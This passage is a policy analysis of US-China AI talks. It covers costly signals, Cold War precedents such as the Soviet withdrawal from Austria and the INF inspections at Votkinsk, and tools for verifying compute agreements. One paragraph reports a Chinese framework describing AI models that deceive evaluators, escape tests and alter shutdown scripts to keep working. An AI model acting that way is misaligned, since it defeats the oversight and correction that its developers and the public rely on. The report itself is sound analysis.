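The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that the rival is serious start at 3 to 7. A serious government is eight times as likely as a feigning one to take the costly step, so if the rival takes it, the odds rise to 24 to 7, a probability of 24/31, or 77 per cent.

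If a government does not take a step that requires sacrifice, the estimated probability that it is serious falls only to 21 per cent, because most serious governments would not take the step either. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent chance that a feigning government would take the step. If that chance were 20 per cent, seeing the step would raise the probability that the government is serious only to 46 per cent. Most arguments about a rival's sincerity are about what a government with bad intentions would be willing to do.

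A sceptic who sees a 5 per cent chance that a counterpart is serious would raise that estimate to about 30 per cent after the counterpart takes one step that requires a sacrifice, and to 77 per cent after a second, if the steps are independent. If both steps could have the same innocent or cynical explanation, such as a shortage of money, the second raises the estimate much less.

There is some evidence that governments give up little by attending talks. A participant in the Biden administration's efforts recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was at first unreceptive to AI talks, but changed its mind after realising that the world expected leadership from the two powers and that there was "little downside". The same account describes the incoming Trump administration as dismissing AI safety entirely, so its later willingness to talk isn't strong evidence of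 seriousness by itself either.

### The Soviet withdrawal from Austria

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied Austria together. They spent years negotiating how to restore its independence, and Soviet diplomats came to hundreds of meetings without signing a treaty.

In April 1953, a few weeks after Stalin's death, President Eisenhower said he wanted deeds rather than rhetoric from the new Soviet leaders, and gave signing the Austrian treaty as an example. The Soviet Union signed on 15 May 1955, and its last troops left Austria that September. Austria then declared itself permanently neutral.

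This was a major concession by most standards. The Soviet Union gave up territory that its army held and could have retaken only by invading. In exchange it got Austria's neutrality and deliveries of goods and oil. Eisenhower had also named this as a test two years in advance, which made it harder for Americans to decide afterwards that it had never mattered.

But a hostile Soviet government might have done the same. Neutral Austria and Switzerland separated two NATO members, West Germany and Italy. Austria's example might also have tempted West Germans, whose country had joined the alliance only days before, to consider neutrality. The day before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had founded the Warsaw Pact, which gave it a new legal basis for keeping troops in Hungary and Romania.

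The Soviet withdrawal from Austria helped bring about a summit in Geneva that July, but the leaders settled neither Germany's future nor disarmament. In November 1956, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. Moscow kept its word on Austria, but the withdrawal did not mean that it would give up control of its other neighbours. A costly signal is evidence about the particular thing a government gave up, and that evidence gets weaker as one generalises from it.

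*The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Ole Holsti's study of the public statements of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, found that Dulles tended to attribute friendlier Soviet behaviour to weakness or failure. In the calculation, this amounts to assuming that a hostile Soviet Union under pressure was just as likely to make concessions as a peaceful one, so the belief stays at 30 per cent whether or not the Soviets make them. Dulles may have been right about Austria, but if he was wrong, he could not have learned it from Soviet concessions.

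### How long it took to believe Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. Over the next four years he took several steps to convince Western governments that he wanted to end the military confrontation. The 1987 treaty counts as one of them, even though it was not unilateral, because it required the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States did.

| Step | What the Soviet Union gave up | How a sceptic could explain it |
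|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 to February 1987 | About eighteen months of tests, while the United States kept testing | It could resume at any time, and did |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, December 1987 | More than 1,800 missiles, against about 850 American ones, and its refusal of inspections on its soil | Its intercontinental missiles and its many tanks in Europe remained |
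| Withdrawal from Afghanistan, May 1988 to February 1989 | Its military hold on an allied state | It was failing to win the war |
| Cuts announced at the United Nations, December 1988 | 500,000 troops, and six tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe | It could no longer afford such a large army |

Gorbachev's last step, a promise to withdraw the units that helped tanks cross rivers under fire, was the most informative about Soviet intentions in Europe. An army needs these units mainly to attack, so giving them up would make little difference to a government that only wanted to defend itself but would seriously hamper one planning an invasion.

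Western leaders changed their minds at different speeds. Margaret Thatcher said in December 1984, before Gorbachev took power, that she could do business with him, and by November 1988 she thought the Cold War was over. Ronald Reagan said in Moscow in the spring of 1988 that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. But in January 1989, weeks after the United Nations speech, Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, said that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. The administration spent its first months reviewing its policy, and Bush did not hold a summit with Gorbachev until December 1989, after the Berlin Wall had opened.

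It therefore took almost five years and several steps that required real sacrifices to persuade the most cautious Western government, partly because the early steps were easy to reverse. Economic weakness could also explain nearly all the steps, so they were not independent evidence of seriousness. Kydd treats Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals and gives particular weight to his decision to let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall in 1989. A Soviet leader who was only stalling so that he could defend Eastern Europe later would hardly have given it up.

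Scowcroft had reason to be cautious, since Gorbachev might have changed course or lost power. But waiting was also risky, because a sincere leader may not last. Gorbachev was out of office by the end of 1991. In AI, five years would cover many generations of models, and one or both governments would probably have new leaders before either had decided whether the other was serious.

### How serious is Beijing?

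Chinese AI safety research has grown a great deal. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, and the group has since measured the 60 per cent rise already mentioned. Researchers choose many of their own topics, and diplomats would struggle to fake hundreds of technical papers, so the growth is good evidence of what Chinese scientists worry about. It is weaker evidence of which agreements their government would sign.

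Funding for this research is harder to interpret. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety organisations have almost no funding, partly because Chinese law keeps charities under the Communist Party's leadership. Graduates who care about AI risk are expected to find a "real" job eventually. The shortage of independent safety groups is therefore poor evidence that Chinese people don't care about AI risk. But it leaves most of the work to the state, so state spending on safety research would be useful to watch.

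Chinese experts have also told a domestic audience that they consider some dangers remote. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very capable AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. A government feigning alarm would have wanted a more alarming report, so this one supports Jake Sullivan's impression that the Chinese sincerely found the extreme risks abstract.

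Official concern had increased by September 2026, when TC260, a standards committee supervised by China's internet regulator, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It describes models that deceive their evaluators or escape from tests, and some that altered shutdown scripts to keep working. It also warns that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can predict or control. This is much closer to what the Americans wanted to discuss in Geneva than the Chinese delegation's reported remarks were.

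The framework also makes innovation the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes countries using export controls to block the AI supply chain. The committee put this complaint in a technical document meant largely for Chinese developers, next to flawed chips and faulty software components, so Chinese officials who bring up chips in safety talks may well think they are on topic. An American might instead see the complaint's inclusion as proof that China uses safety to push its trade complaints.

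Beijing gave up little by writing the framework, because it is only guidance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version was not binding either but could preview technical standards and possibly regulation. If binding standards on dangerous capabilities follow, the framework will look like the first stage of a serious policy. If a fourth version describes the danger better but still imposes no duties, the framework will look more like empty talk.

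Beijing does bind its companies where it chooses to. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that some companies must pass security assessments and file documents before offering generative AI to the Chinese public, and that regulators may inspect their training data and algorithms. These rules are about services and their effects on users, so they may not clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model for others to download.

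A government with this much power over its companies could presumably also require them to test for dangerous capabilities, so the lack of such a rule is some evidence that it has other priorities. The evidence is not strong, because inspecting a chatbot's answers is easier than deciding whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that a lack of agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds can stop cooperation even when leaders want it. For example, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models at home. A feigning government might well create such a body to impress foreigners, but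 a serious one might also create it before deciding which ministry should do the testing.

Leading Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It could match a published safety result to only 31 models, and only nine of those had one by the day of release. The article gives no comparable figures for American companies, although the leading ones have published safety reports with some of their major models.

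This is compatible with Concordia's finding that five of ten leading developers had reported safety evaluations, though it looks much worse. Concordia asked whether a company had published results with any release in the past year, while SemiAnalysis counted every release since 2021. A company that published results for one important model and released forty others without any would meet Concordia's standard but score very poorly on SemiAnalysis's. Neither count includes tests that companies don't publish.

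Outsiders may not hear about accidents either. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model found, but later took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. With so little public information, a foreign observer cannot tell a company that tests carefully and says nothing from one that does not test.

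Some companies have begun to accept small commercial costs. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Delaying or restricting a product can lose customers, so these steps are better evidence of seriousness than a speech, but they are evidence only about the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese institute has invited companies to register for voluntary safety assessments. Registration is also limited evidence, because the companies most confident of passing are the likeliest to volunteer.

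Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote before one of the summits that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith (*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). A 2025 essay in The Wire China argued instead that China was taking meaningful steps on safety and that American companies used the story of a race to resist regulation. Kendra Schaefer's position on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* fits the evidence better than either. She thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. If she is right, Beijing could sincerely want to prevent accidents and still have no intention of agreeing to a limit on its best models.

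### How serious is Washington?

President Trump has repeatedly spoken against restraint. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation and told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)).

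These remarks make it less likely that Trump is feigning seriousness, since a president trying to lull Beijing would have said the opposite. They also make it less likely that he wants a binding limit. Because he made them in public, opponents could quote them against him if he later accepted a limit on American companies. That makes it harder for a Chinese official to believe in the joint guardrails Trump announced the next day, but it would also make his signature on a real limit more convincing than that of a president who had always wanted one.

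The main federal commitment is the accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A company that hires a strict auditor and publishes bad results will have made a real sacrifice. Signing the accord involved very little sacrifice, and a Chinese official has as much reason to discount it as an American has to discount the Chinese framework.

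State laws are stronger evidence, because they bind companies. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, points out that how California implements it will matter far outside the state. In 2026 the governor also signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other a registry of AI auditors. On 18 November he published recommendations that go much further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

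These last measures are only proposals. If they became law, California would impose costs on an industry central to its own economy, which is what a costly signal of concern about AI would look like. But California doesn't negotiate with China, and its governor presented the measures as a response to Washington's inaction. They are good evidence that many Americans take the risks seriously, but almost no evidence that the federal government does. If Beijing read them as Trump's intentions, it would make the same mistake as an American who treats a Chinese scientist's paper as Chinese policy.

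Colville notes that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic reported several incidents involving their own agents, although no comprehensive federal rule required them to. These reports are fairly credible because they damaged the companies' reputations and invited investigations. In the most serious case, though, the victim had gone public first, and The Korea Times notes that the head of Hugging Face has publicly wondered what would have happened if it had not.

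Washington has also left its own conditions vague. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people there how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". Nobody can test a promise to consider restraint once the lead is big enough without knowing how big that is. China's promise to support a treaty on autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe" is similarly vague.

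In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2026) finds contradictions on both sides. Xiao writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not published an agenda for them. The November chip rule went against Xiao's advice to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue, but an American government that was serious about cooperation might have issued it too.

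### Tests for both governments

Seth Center's advice to American negotiators was to "test, press and verify" China on any agreement (WVIA). Chinese negotiators could reasonably do the same to the United States. Each would learn more by deciding beforehand what would change its mind, as Eisenhower did with Austria, and by applying the same standard to its own government. Five things are observable without access to secrets:

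- Who comes to the talks. A serious government sends people who understand how to test a model along with people who can commit an agency, and sends them again. Xiao notes that in both countries most of the expertise is in companies and universities while the authority is in government, so one weak delegation may only reflect a weak bureaucracy.
- What each government discloses. The best evidence would be a prompt warning about an embarrassing accident that the other side had not yet discovered. Schaefer expects China to shut the door after a major incident, as it did with COVID-19, so a Chinese warning would be especially informative.
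- Which costs it accepts at home. Either government could impose binding duties on its leading developers based on what their models can do, and then penalise a prominent company for breaking them. A rule that nobody enforces is barely better than a speech.
- Whether it states its conditions. Washington could name the lead at which it would accept a slower pace. Beijing could say which definition of an autonomous weapon it would accept in a treaty, and both could answer a specific proposal with a draft of their own.
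- Whether safety talks continue during a quarrel. If Beijing retaliates over chips or Washington adds new controls, the government that still sends its experts to the next meeting is giving up a convenient way to show its anger.

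## Verification tools and what each can detect

The five tests above require no access to a rival's secrets. Checking whether the rival obeys a limit on its AI models would require a lot of access, as well as a limit to check against. Neither the United States nor China had announced a limit on training AI models by November 2026, so an inspector visiting a data centre in either country that month could have counted the chips but would have had no limit to compare the count with.

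Verification can expose cheating once a rule exists, but it does little against the other kinds of exploitation. For example, a government can attend every meeting and never sign anything without breaking a rule.

| Kind of exploitation | Can verification expose it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining time | Only if the parties agreed to pause and one kept working | Memoirs and speeches such as Rouhani's; a refusal to set dates |
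| Extracting information | No, and inspections may make it easier | Signs that the rival is using what its delegates heard |
| Swaying the other side's debate | No | Investigations of fake accounts and hidden payments |
| Shifting blame | No | Accepting the offer in principle and asking for a draft |
| Signing without complying | Yes, if the rule is precise and the breach leaves traces | Defectors and leaked documents |

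The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen would be especially hard to verify because no satellite or chip count can show whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation before approving a strike. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of AI verification, covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It notes that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military uses.

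### Four things to establish

Imagine that two countries agree not to release a very large model until it has passed certain safety tests. Each declares its big data centres and what it uses them for. According to Baker and colleagues, the other side then has to establish four things:

- The declared work is what the chips really did.
- That work obeys the rule.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
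- There are no large undeclared data centres.

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rule on a large scale. But a cheat has to get past the checks on only one, and will choose the easiest. If the verifying side would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the cheat will hide a data centre and face a 20 per cent chance of detection.

Baker and colleagues describe more than 20 mechanisms and arrange the strongest into six "layers", each of which could in principle establish all four points. One layer uses features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, which either read data passing between machines or measure physical quantities such as power. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. Several layers depend on inspections, which are not a separate layer.

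Even perfect verification would show only that a country had followed the rule as written. A model trained within a compute limit may still be dangerous, and Baker and colleagues consider writing good technical rules an unsolved problem.

### Counting and locating chips

Chips are easier to track than software because they are physical and very few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer following chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, which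 makes each site harder to notice.

The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable today, but notes they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels in place of equipment they had already shipped, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) conclude in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors should confirm who is showing them round and check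 that the machines work. They still rate on-site inspection as highly effective.

Another proposal is to ask owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. If a company has secretly moved 5 per cent of its chips elsewhere, 60 random requests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works only if the company can't quickly get the missing chip back.

A less intrusive method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take four milliseconds to travel there and back, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. This reveals only the chip's approximate location. But anyone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself could have a different machine reply.

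Avellar and Grunewald expect this method could be in use within about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart think it probably needs chips that are better protected against tampering. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive for companies, while Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a well-funded government trying to break the system.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that tools developed for American export controls could later serve an international agreement. This would be an efficient way to test the tools, but China never agreed to those controls. A Chinese official would have reason to regard a chip that reports its location to American companies as surveillance, and would probably view the idea more favourably if American data centres had to provide similar information to China.

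Undeclared chips are the hardest part of the problem. The research organisation Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite pictures for large AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of the worldwide total, it could name the companies that owned 15.7 million chips. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could presumably do better by using spies and subpoenas.

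Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Baker and colleagues count a few thousand chips as large-scale, so a serious breach could fit in a building that satellites would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as developers learn to build powerful models with less compute. If every new chip were monitored from the time it left the factory, only chips made before the agreement could be hidden, but this would require inspectors in chip factories both inside and outside China.

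### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre that answers customers' questions can also train a forbidden model, so counting its chips is not enough.

The most exact method is to have the chips record their own work. Many chips already have a feature called secure boot, which stops them from running unapproved basic software. Approved software could sign a record of which data and code produced a given model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine their secrets inside a sealed program. An American examiner could test a Chinese model without being able to copy it, and the Chinese developer could not read the questions in advance. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and a group called OpenMined.

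This requires very secure chips. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also each have to trust records produced by chips the other had designed.

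Some proposals would make chips block forbidden work. That would prevent a breach as well as reveal it, but whoever controlled the approvals might be able to shut down a rival's data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, because engineers can attach them to existing chips and design them purely for security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes hashes of all the data that passes through. These are short fingerprints that change if the data changes but do not reveal it. The inspecting country receives only the fingerprints and later picks some at random. The operator then has to supply the matching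 data to a secure facility, where computers check the data against the fingerprints and repeat the declared work to see whether it gives the same result.

The inspecting country does not need to check every record. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The operator can watch the cable carrying the fingerprints to make sure nothing else gets out, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

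The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the work itself. Guards or cameras would have to make sure there were no other cables. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. Making one that could withstand a hostile intelligence service would presumably take much longer. Devices that read the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but according to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to accommodate them.

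Physical sensors give a rougher picture. The inspecting country can use a power meter to estimate how much computing a data centre has done. It can then rerun random parts of the declared work on trusted computers to check that the declarations are honest, subtract the declared work from the estimate, and judge whether the remainder is large enough to hide a breach. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 3 per cent would leave the equivalent of 3,000 chips unaccounted for, so this method is least useful at the largest data centres unless the measurements are very precise.

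Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, an agreement could allow groups of 128 chips to exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for many groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code, and the method would need only small changes to existing technology. However, it would stop a data centre from switching between serving users and training, which its owner may want to do every day.

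### Employees and spies

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might disclose a breach. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, rewards for reporting a breach and protection afterwards. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their answers.

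If 300 people know about a breach and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 78 per cent. If only 30 know, it is 14 per cent. A government can reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people, which will become easier as AI systems take over engineering work. Each person's chance of reporting also depends on what happens to informants. Biopreparat employed thousands and kept the scale of its work hidden for seventeen years. An engineer who told a journalist about a suspected violation would take a much greater risk in China than in the United States, so a whistleblower programme would probably reveal more about American laboratories than about Chinese ones.

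Intelligence agencies don't need the other country's permission, and both countries already use them. They can look for every kind of breach, but if a government learns of one from a secret source, it may not be able to prove it to anyone else without losing the source.

The table compares the main tools. Its estimates come from the works discussed above.

| Tool | What it can show | Access it needs | Readiness |
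|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Declared chips are present and working | Entry to data centres | Usable now |
| Timing a chip's replies | The chip is within a certain distance | A connection to the chip | About a year for export controls, probably longer against a state |
| Satellites and public records | Large undeclared data centres | None | In use, unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
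| Features built into chips | Which data and code produced a model | Secure chips and approved software | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Devices on network cables | Whether traffic matches declared work | Cables and a secure place for analysis | Detailed designs; months for a demonstration, longer for a secure version |
| Power meters and repeated work | How much computing is unaccounted for | Sensors near the chips and trusted computers | Unsolved technical problems |
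| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Private contact with employees | Usable now, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | None | In use, effectiveness unclear |

Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. The exception among the more advanced ones is a secure processor attached to an existing chip, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years. They published that estimate in November 2024, but the two years would start only when someone decided to do the work.

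They are nevertheless optimistic that countries could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. If a chip's hardware can't verify how the chip has been used, an inspector can monitor it on site. The United States and China would then have to accept the most intrusive inspections in the first years of an agreement, when they are likely to trust each other least.

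### Combining imperfect checks

Every tool will miss some breaches, so most proposals combine several. If six checks each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a breach, and they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, which leaves about an 88 per cent chance that at least one detects it.

Verification checks are much less effective in combination if they share a weakness. For example, several might rely on the same secret key or the same false list of data centres. Suppose there are six checks and an even chance that the cheat has found a way to defeat them all. Otherwise, each independently has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a breach. Each check alone would then detect 30 per cent of breaches, but all six together would detect only about half.

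| Relationship between the checks | One check | All six |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 88% |
| Even chance of a shared weakness that defeats all six | 30% | 50% |
| Whatever defeats one defeats all | 30% | 30% |

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, which is plausible for methods as different as power metering and whistleblowing. Employees may also notice attempts to tamper with the technical checks. But the calculation applies only to checks for the same breach, and adding more ways to monitor declared data centres does not help find a hidden one.

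A higher chance of detection also makes deeper agreements possible. In the earlier example of a deep agreement, raising the chance of detection from 20 to 88 per cent would shorten the retaliation needed from about 38 years to eight and a half.

Adding checks also adds false alarms. If each of the six checks wrongly reports a breach 5 per cent of the time, an honest country will set off at least one alarm 26 per cent of the time. An official who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival is cheating should raise that estimate only to about 27 per cent after one or more alarms. If the official waits for at least two alarms, an honest country will set off that many only 3 per cent of the time, and the estimate rises to about 66 per cent. But the six checks then catch 58 per cent of breaches instead of 88 per cent.

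A government can get some of the benefit of both approaches by responding to a single alarm with a request for clarification. Baker and colleagues suggest starting this way and moving on to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties if the answers are unsatisfactory.

### What monitoring gives away

Inspectors may see more than they came to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states sign so few arms agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

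Their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Consider a state that has promised not to build a weapon. Let λ be its chance of succeeding within a year if it tries in secret, *k* the cost of trying, and *G* what it would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. Let *S* be the benefit of the agreement that the other side can withdraw, and τ the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out interest, the state keeps its promise if

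[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, since the other party withdraws the benefit when it catches the attempt or when the weapon appears. The right side is the state's expected gain. With the invented values λ = 0.2, *k* = 2, *S* = 30 and *G* = 100, monitoring has to detect at least 50 per cent of attempts. If the weapon becomes more valuable, so that *G* = 130, monitoring has to detect at least 75 per cent. Suppose the state can tolerate inspections that would detect up to 60 per cent of attempts, but anything more would expose its defences. An agreement is then possible only in the first case.

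Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed no other secrets, the two sides could always reach an agreement by making the monitoring thorough enough, however great the temptation to cheat. If they are right, a government that wants AI agreements should put as much effort into inspections that protect secrets as into inspections that find violations. Better technology will not necessarily help, because the same satellites and software can also make spying more effective, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out.

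Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the great powers could count one another's without inspectors, and they agreed to limit them in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. They could not tell so easily whether a factory was making civilian or military aircraft. Britain refused the inspections that would have settled the question, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies its forces had. Even with ships, the British Admiralty expected monitoring from a distance to reveal a large excess in size but not a small one, which left room for cheating like Japan's and Italy's overweight cruisers.

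### The missile plant at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union managed this trade-off in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles covered by this treaty travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so inspectors had to see them up close. In the first round of negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held secrets about stealth technology and radar.

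The final treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at listed sites. Each country could carry out up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's former missile plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah.

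Inspectors at the Magna and Votkinsk plants watched what came out of the gate. At Magna, they could inspect vehicles carrying a missile stage or cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Votkinsk still made missiles that the treaty allowed, so the Americans installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could show whether the missile in a railway car was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. An American nurse who worked at Votkinsk remembered that people living at the site had to ask a day in advance to leave and always had an escort.

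CargoScan caused a serious dispute in March 1990. Soviet officials had raised concerns about its safety, its operating procedures and the magnetic tapes that stored its data, and had not agreed that it was ready for use. On 1 March, a missile was due to leave the plant, and the Americans asked to scan it. Its railway car sat in the American compound for eight days. Soviet officials then moved it out unscanned, and two more missiles also left unscanned, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries agreed on new procedures after five days at the plant, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

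The Americans had good reason to call this a denial of their treaty rights. But Soviet staff had also opened the first missile's canister when the American commander asked to look inside. A government trying to smuggle out a banned missile is unlikely to have done that. The refusal fits better with Soviet worries about the machine and what its tapes recorded.

Coe and Vaynman think the treaty became possible because both sides came to see narrower inspections as safe. The Soviet leadership had decided that its generals objected to inspections mostly to protect themselves from embarrassment. It is hard to tell how much these views helped cause the agreement, because a leader who already wanted a treaty had good reason to conclude that inspections were harmless.

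Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years. From 2014, the US State Department reported that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. By then the United States had no right to inspect under the treaty, so it had to rely on its own intelligence. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

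### How AI models differ from missiles

An inspector can often tell whether a treaty bans a missile by measuring it. AI models are harder to check because they are files that someone can copy in hours, and the chips that train a forbidden model look just like those that translate emails. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to limit the valuable civilian ones. A country would find it harder to give up its AI data centres than a class of missiles, which it could give up without making its people poorer.

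Inspecting AI would also bring inspectors closer to secrets than inspecting missiles did. At Votkinsk, the Americans could learn whether a missile was banned without learning how it worked. To find out how a company trained a model, an inspector may need its data and code, its most valuable secrets. The most promising AI proposals are therefore designed to answer one narrow question, as CargoScan was. A fingerprint shows whether a record is genuine without disclosing it, and slow cables show that a group of chips can't efficiently join a large training run. Research on such methods also reveals less than most other joint work on AI safety.

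AI developers also change their methods every few months, whereas the missiles that inspectors monitored in 1988 would keep much the same design for years. An inspection procedure that took two years to negotiate might apply to a kind of training that companies no longer used.

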